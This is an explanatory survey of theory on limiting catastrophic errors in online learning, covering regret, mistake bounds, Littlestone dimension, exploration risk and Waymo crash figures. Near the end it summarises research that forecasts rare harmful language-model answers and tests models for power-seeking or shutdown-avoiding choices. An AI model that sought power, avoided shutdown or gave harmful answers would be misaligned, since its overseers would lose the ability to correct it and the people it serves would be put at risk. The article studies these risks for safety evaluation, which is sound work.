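# Bounding the number of catastrophic errors in online learning

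## What online learning is and why catastrophic errors need their own count

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies learners who have to act while they are still learning. The learner receives one input at a time, commits to a prediction or an action, and then finds out something about the outcome. Researchers judge the learner by everything it does from the first input onward, not by the quality of its final rule.

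Most guarantees in the field limit the learner's total or average loss. A learner can meet such a limit and still make a few irreparable errors. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calls such errors catastrophes, and its examples include serious medical errors and the crash of a robotic vehicle. A smaller group of researchers tries to limit the number of catastrophes directly. They study which assumptions make that number finite or zero, and what the learner has to give up in exchange.

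### The protocol and regret

In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz explain online learning with the example of a weather forecaster. On day t, the forecaster sees an input x_t, a set of barometric measurements, and predicts whether it will rain tomorrow. The next day, the forecaster learns whether the prediction was right and can adjust before predicting again. This repeats for T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In the simplest version, each wrong prediction adds 1 to the loss and each right one adds 0, so the total loss is the number of mistakes.

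The forecaster starts with a set of candidate rules, called a class. One simple class contains the rule "rain whenever the pressure is at or below θ" for each cut-off θ. The setting is realizable if some rule in the class gets every day right, for instance if it rains exactly when the pressure is at or below 1,003 hectopascals. The forecaster can then permanently discard any rule that gets a day wrong. After a rainy day at 995 and a dry day at 1,015, the remaining rules, called the version space, are those with cut-offs from 995 up to just under 1,015.

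No single cut-off predicts real weather perfectly. The agnostic setting therefore doesn't assume that any rule is perfect. Because the labels may be partly noise, no fixed limit on the number of mistakes can be guaranteed. Theorists instead measure regret, which is the learner's loss minus the loss of a reference over the same rounds. Here the reference is the best single rule in the class. If the best cut-off is wrong on 300 days out of 1,000 and the forecaster is wrong on 340, the regret is 40. Ben-David et al. describe regret as how sorry the learner is, in hindsight, not to have followed the best rule.

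Low regret can be guaranteed only if the adversary is restricted. An adversary that hears each prediction before choosing the outcome can make the learner err on all T rounds. One of the two rules "always rain" and "never rain" must be right at least half the time, so the regret is at least T/2. The usual remedy is to make the adversary fix the label before the prediction and to let the learner randomise. Under those conditions, Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for a class of N rules, some learner has expected regret of at most √(½ · T · ln N). With 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186 more mistakes than the best rule makes, or fewer than 0.02 per round. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, which is what theorists mean by sublinear regret.

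### Where the inputs come from, and what the learner hears back

The difficulty of the problem depends heavily on how the inputs are chosen. Random inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, as if each day's weather were a fresh draw from a stable climate. If the inputs are adversarial, they may arrive in the worst possible order for the learner, so a guarantee against an adversary is one that holds for every sequence.

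Cut-off rules, which label each number between 0 and 1 by which side of a cut-off it falls on, show how wide the gap is. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary who first reveals that 0 and 1 have opposite labels. The adversary then asks about 1/2 and chooses its label by coin flip, which leaves the true cut-off in one half of the interval. The adversary repeats this with the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on. Some cut-off always fits all the labels, so the setting stays realizable, but the learner can do no better than guess and is wrong on about half of all rounds, however long the game lasts.

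The class in this example is very simple by the standard measure, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label those inputs in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Cut-off rules can label any single pressure reading "rain" or "dry", but no cut-off can label a reading of 990 "dry" and a reading of 1,010 "rain", so their VC dimension is 1. Rules with two cut-offs, "rain between a and b", can produce all four labellings of any two readings. They can't label the middle of three readings "dry" and the outer two "rain", so their VC dimension is 2. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from random inputs. When an adversary chooses the inputs, a stricter measure is needed, the Littlestone dimension, which counts the mistakes the adversary can force. It is infinite for cut-offs on an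 interval.

Smooth inputs lie between uniformly random inputs and fully adversarial ones. In each round, the adversary picks a distribution, possibly after watching everything so far, and the input is drawn from it at random. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) requires that no region receive more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. With σ = 1 the inputs are uniform, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary regains full control. If σ = 0.1 in the halving attack, then after ten halvings the uncertain stretch is 1/1,024 of the interval, and the adversary can land the next input inside it with a probability of at most about 1%. The attack can no longer force regular mistakes, and the paper proves that finite VC dimension is again enough for sublinear regret. The assumption may not describe a real stream of inputs, because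 it rules out the case in which someone keeps presenting the one input the learner gets wrong.

The remaining choice is what feedback the learner gets. Under full feedback, the learner sees the correct label after every round, whatever it did, as the forecaster does by looking out of the window. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) defines censored feedback as hiding the label whenever the learner abstains, that is, declines to predict. For example, a doctor who withholds a drug never finds out whether the patient would have tolerated it. A learner that abstains therefore loses information as well as an opportunity, and one that is too cautious at the start may never learn.

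### How a total conceals a disaster

Suppose two delivery robots each make 1,000 trips. One scrapes a kerb on every trip, for a loss of 0.1 each time. The other makes 999 perfect trips and hits a pedestrian on the remaining one, an error to which the designers have assigned a loss of 100. Both robots have a total loss of 100, an average loss of 0.1 per trip, and the same regret relative to a flawless driver.

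Designers could penalize accidents more heavily, but standard theory limits how large the penalty can be. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that analyses of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward, normally assume bounded rewards. The loss from any single action is then bounded too, so the learner can try everything once and make up the losses later. This amounts to assuming that catastrophes do not happen. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and a scraped kerb loses 0.1, a fatal accident can count for no more than ten scraped kerbs.

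Totals can also mislead when good rounds cancel bad ones. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that must earn reward while keeping an expected safety score above a threshold. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action affects the state the learner faces next.) The learner plays one policy per episode, and earlier analyses of a popular family of algorithms added up the safety shortfalls over all episodes. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the scores alternate between 8 and 12. The shortfalls then alternate between +2 and −2, so they sum to zero after 100 episodes, although the learner was unsafe in 50 of them. Müller and his co-authors observe that if a vehicle hits a wall, it doesn't help anyone for it to drive overly safely in the next episode. These algorithms do tend to oscillate around the best policy,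 so they are right only on average.

They sum only the positive shortfalls, which gives 100 instead of zero in the example. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) contains the same kind of count, and *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) extends it to single steps, so that a safe step cannot offset a dangerous one within the same episode. This is a clear improvement, but the result is still a sum of magnitudes. A hundred violations of size 1 and one violation of size 100 give the same total, just as the two robots did. The guarantees are also still sublinear, so they limit the average violation per round but allow the total to keep growing.

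### The Heaven or Hell problem

Even when catastrophes are counted properly, a learner may be unable to avoid them. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) illustrates the basic obstacle with an example later called the Heaven or Hell problem. A learner faces two actions, 0 and 1, and has tried neither. In one possible world, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 on every round from then on, and action 0 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. The learner can observe nothing beforehand that distinguishes the worlds, and it cannot undo its first choice.

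A learner that picks action 1 collects T in one world and nothing in the other. If it instead picks action 1 with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the world where action 1 is good and pT in the world where it is bad. The larger of these is at least T/2, so no strategy can guarantee expected regret below T/2 in both worlds.

In a milder problem with the same two actions and rewards, the learner can choose again on every round. It tries one action, sees a 0 or a 1, switches if necessary, and loses at most 1 in total. The Heaven or Hell learner gets the same information after its first move, but can no longer use it. It also cannot avoid unknown actions, because one of them may lead to Heaven.

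Hutter also considered a more lenient measure, which compares the learner's decisions with the best ones available from its current state. The fatal choice then counts as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards. Hutter thought this in a sense fairer, because the learner had too little information to choose well. That seems right for assigning blame, but the approach fails badly as a measure of safety. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent in Hell passes such a test on every later round, since all its actions there are equally worthless.

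Learners that meet that less demanding standard in the long run can still be destroyed or incapacitated. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that such agents must try everything infinitely often, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever. Every conceivable event therefore either happens eventually or becomes impossible to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to, which the paper calls being incapacitated.

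A guarantee against catastrophe therefore needs an assumption that lets the learner tell the two worlds apart or spares it the choice. The most common assumption is that every error is recoverable, either because someone resets the learner after each episode or because it can always get from any state to any other. This rules out catastrophe altogether. When errors can be permanent, researchers use five other assumptions, often several at once.

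- The learner knows a class of rules that contains the true one, so that what it sees on some inputs settles the answer on others.
- It has a harmless refusal, such as the "I don't know" that Li, Littman and Walsh, in *Knows What It Knows*, allow their learners to give in place of a prediction.
- It has a helper, usually called a mentor, who shows what they would do on the current input.
- Similar inputs have similar consequences, so that an action known to be safe in one situation is probably safe in a close match; one version of this goes by the name of local generalization.
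- It starts out with a policy known to be safe, preferably with some margin, and explores only as far as that margin allows.

A mentor, similarity between inputs, and a known class of policies are each rarely enough alone. Plaut and colleagues combine all three because a mentor is of little use to a learner that cannot tell when to ask for help.

### Three separate counts

Each of these assumptions has a drawback, usually one that a count of catastrophes doesn't measure. A learner that refuses every input never causes a disaster, but it never does anything useful either. If it instead asks its mentor on every round, it is as safe as the mentor but takes over none of the work. A limit on catastrophes is therefore of little use without a second limit, on abstentions or mentor queries. Ordinary loss, such as scraped kerbs, delays and the reward a bolder learner would have collected, is a third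 quantity. Regret is a good measure of it because later rounds can make up for it.

A single score that counts an error as 1 and an abstention as, say, 0.1 gives 10 errors with no abstentions the same total as 100 abstentions with no errors. If the errors are fatal, this is the same problem as with the robots. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, count wrong predictions and unwarranted abstentions separately. They argue that in medical diagnosis or autonomous driving, an abstention can bring in a human, which is often far less harmful than a wrong prediction. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues likewise treat regret and mentor queries as two objectives that the agent must meet separately. They note that the two could be merged, but that it is unclear how to weight them.

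Counting mistakes and abstentions separately also allows guarantees of different strength. For several of their learners, Blanchard and colleagues prove a limit on mistakes that holds in every run and a limit on abstentions that holds only on average over runs. This suits someone who fears mistakes but merely dislikes abstentions.

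## Why a small catastrophe rate still allows many catastrophes

A limit on catastrophes can apply to their rate, such as one per million rounds, or to their total over the learner's lifetime. The expected number of catastrophes is the rate times the number of rounds, so a widely used system, which plays a great many rounds, can cause many catastrophes even at a low rate.

### The arithmetic

If each round has the same probability p of a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes over T rounds is pT. When p is one in a million and the system runs for a billion rounds, the expected number is 1,000.

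If the first catastrophe would destroy the learner, its chance of surviving matters more than the expected number of catastrophes. If each round independently carries a probability p of catastrophe, the chance of surviving T rounds is (1 − p)^T. With p at one in a million, the learner has an even chance of lasting 693,000 rounds, a 37% chance of lasting a million, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million. To survive T rounds with 99% probability, it needs p to be about 0.01/T or lower, so running it ten times as long requires a rate ten times lower. Because survival chances multiply, Plaut, Zhu and Russell have their learner maximise the product of its payoffs instead of the sum.

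The formula pT holds whether or not the rounds are independent, but the survival formula assumes independence. For example, a fleet of cars might all run the same software, with a one-in-a-million chance that it has a fault that makes every trip a disaster, and no chance of disaster otherwise. Each trip then has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and the expected number over a billion trips is still 1,000, but the chance of no disaster at all is 99.9999%.

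### Falling rates and rising counts at Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo estimates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, so its cars' rate is 82% lower. Over that many miles, however, even the lower rate amounts to about 182 injury crashes.

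The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Waymo's cars had 34 crashes in which an airbag went off in their first 96 million miles, up to June 2025, or 0.35 per million miles. A year later, Waymo's total was 79, or 0.29 per million. The rate for the added miles alone was about 0.26. With so few crashes, the drop in the rate could be chance, but the total still more than doubled.

The contrast is sharper for crashes of every kind, most of them minor. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. The company's crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to under 6 in 2026. Of its 186 crashes in the county in 2026 up to early October, just over 80% caused no apparent injury, and the taxi was standing still in 82.

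Few of these crashes would count as catastrophes. The nearest category in Waymo's data is crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and the published figures imply about three of those in 271.3 million miles. At that rate, 10 billion miles would produce about 110 such crashes, compared with 2,100 for human drivers. That is a strong reason to prefer the software, but it doesn't limit the total number of serious crashes, which will keep growing for as long as the cars keep driving.

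### When the total stays finite

Sublinear regret guarantees that a learner's average error rate falls over time, but it doesn't guarantee that the total number of errors is finite. Suppose the reference policy makes no errors, each of the learner's errors adds 1 to its regret, and its regret over T rounds is √T. The learner may then make 10,000 errors over 100 million rounds and 100,000 over 10 billion. Regret of this size corresponds to an error chance of about 1/(2√t) on round t, which stays above one in a million until round 250 billion.

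By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, if the probabilities of a catastrophe in each round have a finite sum over all rounds, then with probability 1 only finitely many catastrophes occur. If the sum is infinite and the rounds are independent, then infinitely many occur with probability 1.

A learner's rounds are not independent, because each outcome changes what the learner does next. Paul Lévy's conditional form of the Borel–Cantelli lemma covers such cases. Let q_t be the chance of a catastrophe on round t given all earlier rounds. Then, with probability 1, the number of catastrophes is finite exactly when q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + … is finite.

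The proof in *Localization of reinforced random walks* (2011) tracks the difference between the number of events so far and the sum of their conditional probabilities so far. Like a player's winnings in a fair game, this difference has an expected change of zero on every round. If the sum stays finite, the difference converges, so the count stays finite too. If the sum grows without limit, the difference grows more slowly than the sum, so the count must also grow without limit.

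The fleet with the possible software fault shows why the conditioning matters. Before the first trip, every trip has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and these chances add up to infinity, yet there will almost certainly never be a disaster. If the first trip goes well, the conditional chance of disaster on every later trip is zero, so the sum of the conditional chances is finite.

How fast the chance has to fall becomes clear from a few schedules.

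| Chance of catastrophe on round t | Expected number in 1 million rounds | Expected number in 1 billion rounds | Expected number in endless play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1,000 | infinite |
| 1/(2√t) | about 1,000 | about 31,600 | infinite |
| 0.01/t | 0.14 | 0.21 | infinite |
| 0.01/t² | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

If the chance of a catastrophe in round t is 0.01/t², the chances over all rounds add up to less than 0.017. The chance of ever suffering a catastrophe is at most this sum, so the learner has a better than 98% chance of never suffering one. If the chance is instead 0.01/t, the sum grows without bound, and if the rounds are also independent, catastrophes are certain to keep happening.

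In practice that certainty may not matter much, because the sum for 0.01/t grows so slowly that it takes about 10^43 rounds to reach 1. A finite sum can still be far too large. If the chance is 1,000,000/t², capped at 1, the learner suffers a catastrophe on each of the first 1,000 rounds and can expect about 1,000 more after that. A useful guarantee therefore has to establish how large the sum is up to the horizon in question, as well as whether it converges.

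### Why a cap on expected cost is a rate

Müller and colleagues study constrained Markov decision processes, which usually cap the learner's expected cost per episode. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the expected number of catastrophes per episode. A learner that always meets a cap of 0.001 may still cause 1,000 catastrophes in a million episodes.

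Summing only the positive violations, as Müller and his co-authors do, does not help here, because the expected cost of the learner in this example never exceeds the cap. The same is true of methods that start from a policy known to be safe and stay within the cap while learning. With these methods, zero violations means zero catastrophes only if the cap is zero.

Designers could instead lower the cap over time, for example to 0.01/k² on episode k, which would keep the expected total below 0.017. This works only if some policy can meet the cap. If even the most careful driving carries a one-in-a-million risk per trip, no driver can comply after the hundredth trip. Staying within the cap, and so keeping the number of catastrophes finite, would then require refusing every later trip.

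### Agents that never stop exploring

Some learners' risk of catastrophe stays up because they keep experimenting. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that certain agents must try everything infinitely often. The proof relies on the breadth of the agents' guarantee, which requires them to eventually do as well as their current state allows in every world that a computer program could simulate.

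Suppose such an agent pulls a certain lever five times and never again, although the lever stays within reach. A program could describe a world that matches everything the agent has seen but where a sixth pull brings maximal reward forever. The agent would have the same experiences in that world, so it would also stop after five pulls there and pass up the reward at every later opportunity, which breaks the guarantee. The agent therefore has to pull a sixth time, and the same argument applies to the seventh pull and all later ones. Only an agent that already gets near-maximal reward forever is exempt, because it has almost nothing to gain from exploring.

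If each pull has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n pulls is at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, that is 37% after 1,000 pulls and less than 0.005% after 10,000. Spacing the pulls further apart only delays the agent's destruction, because the sum of infinitely many chances of at least ε is infinite. Inq, an agent the paper discusses, explores with a probability that falls to zero but still tries everything infinitely often.

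An agent can explore less than this, but then it may miss something. For example, it could take a random action with probability 1/t on round t. According to the paper, this may fail to reveal features of the world that show up only at exponentially growing intervals. If a feature shows up only on rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, the chances of exploring on those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Because this sum is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, the agent explores on only finitely many of those rounds. This limits both the damage from exploring on them and what the agent can learn about the feature.

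AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs up all computable worlds and maximises its expected reward, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. The paper illustrates this with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown round and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that round never coming. Trying action 1 at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it on round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 never gives a reward rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up. If action 1 would have started giving rewards on round 500, the agent never finds out. Cohen and his co-authors consider this reasonable, given their result. Giving up doesn't make the agent safe, however, because it had already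 explored at the start, when the untried action could have been fatal.

The argument applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. A learner that knows its world belongs to a narrower class can eventually learn everything it could from experiments. It can then stop exploring and keep its guarantee.

### What a clean test record can show

Developers often can't prove anything about the sum of chances, so they rely on testing. Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without a catastrophe. If the true chance of catastrophe per trial is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The rule of three therefore puts p below 3/n with 95% confidence.

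After a million clean trials, the catastrophe rate could still be as high as three in a million, which would mean 3,000 catastrophes in a billion rounds. To bring the expected number of catastrophes over a deployment of T rounds down to 0.01, the developer would need 300T clean trials.

According to Waymo's figures up to June 2026, its cars had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Los Angeles or Atlanta. They drove 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.045 such crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers there is 0.15, so the record is good evidence that Waymo's cars do better. In Atlanta, they drove only 8.6 million miles. The upper limit is therefore 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't rule out that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

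The rule also assumes that the future resembles the test. A learner that changes after every round breaks this assumption, because earlier versions of it produced part of its catastrophe-free record.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from a record with no failures if they can measure how close each trial came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. An evaluation typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A query that a model almost always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call this frequency the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to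 words.

Their method extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln Q(n) often shrinks as a power of n when n is large. This relationship is a straight line on log-log axes. The researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to larger n.

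Suppose −ln Q(n) is 10 for n = 100 and 5 for n = 1,000, so that it halves with every tenfold increase in n. The one-in-1,000 query then produces a harmful answer 0.7% of the time, and a test that draws one answer from each of 1,000 queries will probably find nothing. Extending the line gives 8% for the one-in-10,000 query and 29% for the one-in-100,000 query, so a developer could identify the risk before any harmful answer had appeared.

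To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with versions of both from before their safety training. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because that takes little computation.

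The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest. Underestimates give developers false confidence. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

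The overall risk of a harmful answer can be high even when no individual query is likely to elicit one. If query i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), which is the survival formula with unequal risks. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 20,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 99.3%. The researchers found the same pattern in their data.

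They also tested for actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of background instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. As they acknowledge, multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

The method has two important weaknesses when used to forecast catastrophes. It assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, but attackers adapt their queries to the model. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, so forecasts for billions of queries are extrapolations. Because a forecast can be off by a factor of 50, it is useful as a warning but is weak evidence of safety. The researchers suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which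 would keep it current as users change their behaviour and let developers estimate how much longer a system can run at low risk.

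## Mistake bounds: a limit on errors that holds forever

A mistake bound limits the total number of wrong predictions a learner makes, however long it runs. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, set out the model that theorists still use to study such bounds. The setting is realizable, meaning that one rule in the learner's class, called the target, gives every input its correct label (0 or 1). The learner also gets full feedback, so it sees the correct label after each prediction. An adversary may choose the target, the inputs and their order. Littlestone measures a learner by the most mistakes that any such choice can cause. If that number is 10, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes even over a trillion rounds.

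### The halving algorithm

Suppose a weather forecaster's barometer gives whole-number readings from 1 to 1,023. The class contains the rules "rain whenever the reading is below j" for each j from 1 to 1,024. The forecaster could follow any rule that fits the record so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least the rule the forecaster was following, so the number of mistakes is at most one less than the number of rules, as Sutherland and Hu (2025) point out in their lecture notes *Online Learning*. With these 1,024 rules, the forecaster makes at most 1,023 mistakes.

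The halving algorithm takes a vote instead:

1. Count how many of the remaining rules predict rain for today's reading and how many predict a dry day.
2. Predict whatever the majority predicts, or either outcome if there is a tie.
3. When the weather is known, discard every rule that was wrong.

If the first reading is 100, then 924 rules predict rain and 100 predict a dry day, so the forecaster predicts rain. Rain would eliminate only 100 rules, while a dry day would mean a mistake but eliminate 924. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, because the majority was wrong. The number of rules falls from 1,024 to at most 512 after one mistake, 256 after two, and 1 after ten. The last rule must be the target, so the forecaster cannot make an eleventh mistake.

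For a class of N rules, the same argument gives at most log₂ N mistakes. With a billion rules, the learner makes at most 29. Doubling the class raises this limit by one, so a designer who is unsure which rules to include can include a great many.

### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

The problem can be easy even when there are many rules. Suppose there are 1,024 readings and 1,024 rules, each of which predicts rain at exactly one reading. The forecaster can predict no rain until its first mistake, which reveals the target rule.

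Littlestone's exact measure uses a mistake tree, which is a plan for the adversary. The top of the tree holds the first input, and two branches, one for each label, lead from each input to the next. In a complete tree of depth d, every path contains d inputs, and for every path some rule in the class fits all the labels along it. The adversary presents the first input, declares the learner's prediction wrong, follows the branch for the opposite label, and repeats this with the next input. After d rounds, the learner has made d mistakes, and some rule still fits all the labels.

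The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that a class allows. In the barometer example, the tree starts with reading 512, continues with 256 or 768, and halves the remaining possibilities at each level, down to depth 10. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 10 mistakes on this class, so halving is optimal for it.

Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm always achieves the best possible mistake bound, which halving doesn't always do. Like halving, it splits the remaining rules into those that predict 0 and those that predict 1, but it follows the group with the larger Littlestone dimension instead of the larger group. Suppose the remaining rules have dimension d. At least one group must have a smaller dimension, because if both had dimension d, joining their trees under the current input would give a complete tree of depth d + 1. A wrong prediction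 leaves only the group with the smaller dimension, so every mistake lowers the dimension by at least 1. At dimension 0, only one rule remains. The algorithm therefore makes at most d mistakes, which is exactly the number that the adversary can force.

Littlestone illustrates the difference with nine rules on eight inputs. Five of the rules each output 1 on only one input, a different one of the first five. The other four output 0 on the first five inputs and 1 on the sixth, with one rule for each combination of labels on the last two. If the sixth input comes first, halving predicts 0 because five of the nine rules do. If that is wrong, four rules remain and halving can make two more mistakes, for a total of three. The standard optimal algorithm never makes more than two. It predicts 1 on the sixth input because the four rules that output 1 there have dimension 2, while the other five have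 dimension 1.

Computing these dimensions can be infeasible. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2024), in *Simple Online Learning with Consistent Oracle*, study learners that can only request a rule that fits the record so far. Their learner needs little computation per prediction, but its mistake bound is of order 256^d. They also prove that no learner with this limited access can guarantee fewer than 3^d mistakes. For d = 10, that is 59,049 mistakes, compared with 10 for a learner without the restriction.

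Some classes can be learned with much less computation. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm learns rules of the form "danger if any of these k warning signs is present". Every sign starts with a weight of 1, and with n possible signs, the algorithm predicts danger when the weights of the signs present add up to more than n/2. It doubles the weights of the signs present after a missed danger and sets them to zero after a false alarm. Winnow makes at most 2k·log₂ n + 2 mistakes, which is 61 for three relevant signs among 1,000. Halving would make at most 27, but would have to track about 166 million rules.

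### When no finite bound exists

Each doubling of the barometer's precision adds one level to the mistake tree. If readings can be any number between 0 and 1, the tree can be arbitrarily deep, so cut-offs on an interval have infinite Littlestone dimension even though their VC dimension is 1. The midpoint attack described earlier used coin flips and made the learner wrong on about half of all rounds. In Sutherland and Hu's version, the adversary instead contradicts each prediction, so the learner is wrong on every round.

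Real instruments have limited precision, and halving makes at most 64 mistakes on cut-offs for 64-bit readings. An assumption about the inputs can also limit mistakes, because the adversary needs inputs ever closer to the cut-off to keep forcing errors. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) discusses the classical assumption, a margin, which keeps every input at least some distance γ from the boundary. For cut-offs between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.001 limits the forecaster to nine mistakes at any precision, because each mistake at least halves the interval where the cut-off can lie, and that interval never becomes shorter than γ. An alternative is to assume that the inputs are smooth.

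A learner may also make finitely many mistakes in every game even though no single bound covers all games. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) proves that a learner can guarantee finitely many mistakes exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, a single tree that never ends. Suppose a bridge can carry any whole number of tonnes up to an unknown limit, and a learner has to predict whether it will hold each load. The learner predicts that it will hold until it fails under a load of x tonnes. Only x possible limits then remain, so halving makes at most log₂ x further mistakes. The total is finite, but nobody can state a bound beforehand because the first failure could come at 10 tonnes or at 10 billion. If the class has an infinite tree, as the class of cut-offs on an interval does, the adversary can force a mistake on every round.

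### Knowing the inputs in advance

The midpoint attack also fails if the adversary must announce all the inputs at the start. A cut-off can split 1,023 known readings in only 1,024 ways, so the forecaster makes at most ten mistakes, even if the readings come from a continuous interval. For n known inputs, the limit is log₂(n + 1). *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) proves that for any class, the optimal number of mistakes equals n, grows like log n, or stays below a constant.

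Advance knowledge can also help when the Littlestone dimension d is finite. In *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) settled the 30-year-old question of how much. They prove that for every class, the learner can still be forced to make at least on the order of √d mistakes, and that for some classes this bound can be achieved. For d = 10,000, advance knowledge can therefore reduce the worst-case number of mistakes from 10,000 to on the order of 100.

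The proof of the lower bound uses an adversary that contradicts the learner only when a large enough share of the rules would remain. If a contradiction left only one rule, the learner would make one mistake but could make no more after it.

The classes that can be learned with only √d mistakes rely on the fact that some codes convey the same information with fewer wrong guesses. The number 53 is 110101 in binary, and an adversary can make someone guessing the digits get all six wrong. The same number can be written as a string of 64 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position gives the number. Someone who always guesses 0 learns the number with only one mistake. Chase and colleagues build classes in which many labels work like the digits of such a string, so the learner can identify the target mostly from rounds it gets right.

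This is attractive if mistakes are catastrophic, but how much it helps depends on the class. If the class contains every possible labelling of d inputs, knowing some of the labels doesn't help the learner predict the others, and the adversary can still force d mistakes. The learner also needs the complete list of inputs, which might be available for a batch of stored medical scans but not for a car in traffic.

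### What randomization gains

A learner can also randomise its predictions, which helps if the adversary can't see the random draw. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, by Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), shows exactly how much. The adversary walks down a mistake tree, choosing each branch by coin flip, so every prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong and the expected number of mistakes is half the average length of a random path. The tree can be lopsided, with some paths ending early, and the best possible bound is half the largest average length of any mistake tree for the class. This bound is always between d/2 and d.

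For the 1,024 barometer rules, randomization lowers the bound from 10 to 5. In other cases, it helps much less. One example has three inputs and four rules: one rule always outputs 0, and the other three each output 1 on only one input, which is different for each rule. The adversary asks about the inputs in turn and stops at the first 1. The average path length is 1.75, and the bound is half that, 0.875, compared with 1 for a deterministic learner.

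Randomization therefore prevents at most half of the mistakes. It also weakens the guarantee, because the limit of 5 holds only on average, whereas the forecaster's limit of 10 holds in every run.

### Mistake bounds as a safety guarantee

A mistake bound is useful against catastrophes only if the learner can survive as many mistakes as the bound allows. A deterministic learner that must always predict can't guarantee zero mistakes for any class of two or more rules, because any two different rules disagree on some input, and the adversary can present that input first and contradict the prediction. A bound of 10 is useful to a company that can afford to lose ten cheap drones in testing, but it doesn't protect the passengers of an aircraft.

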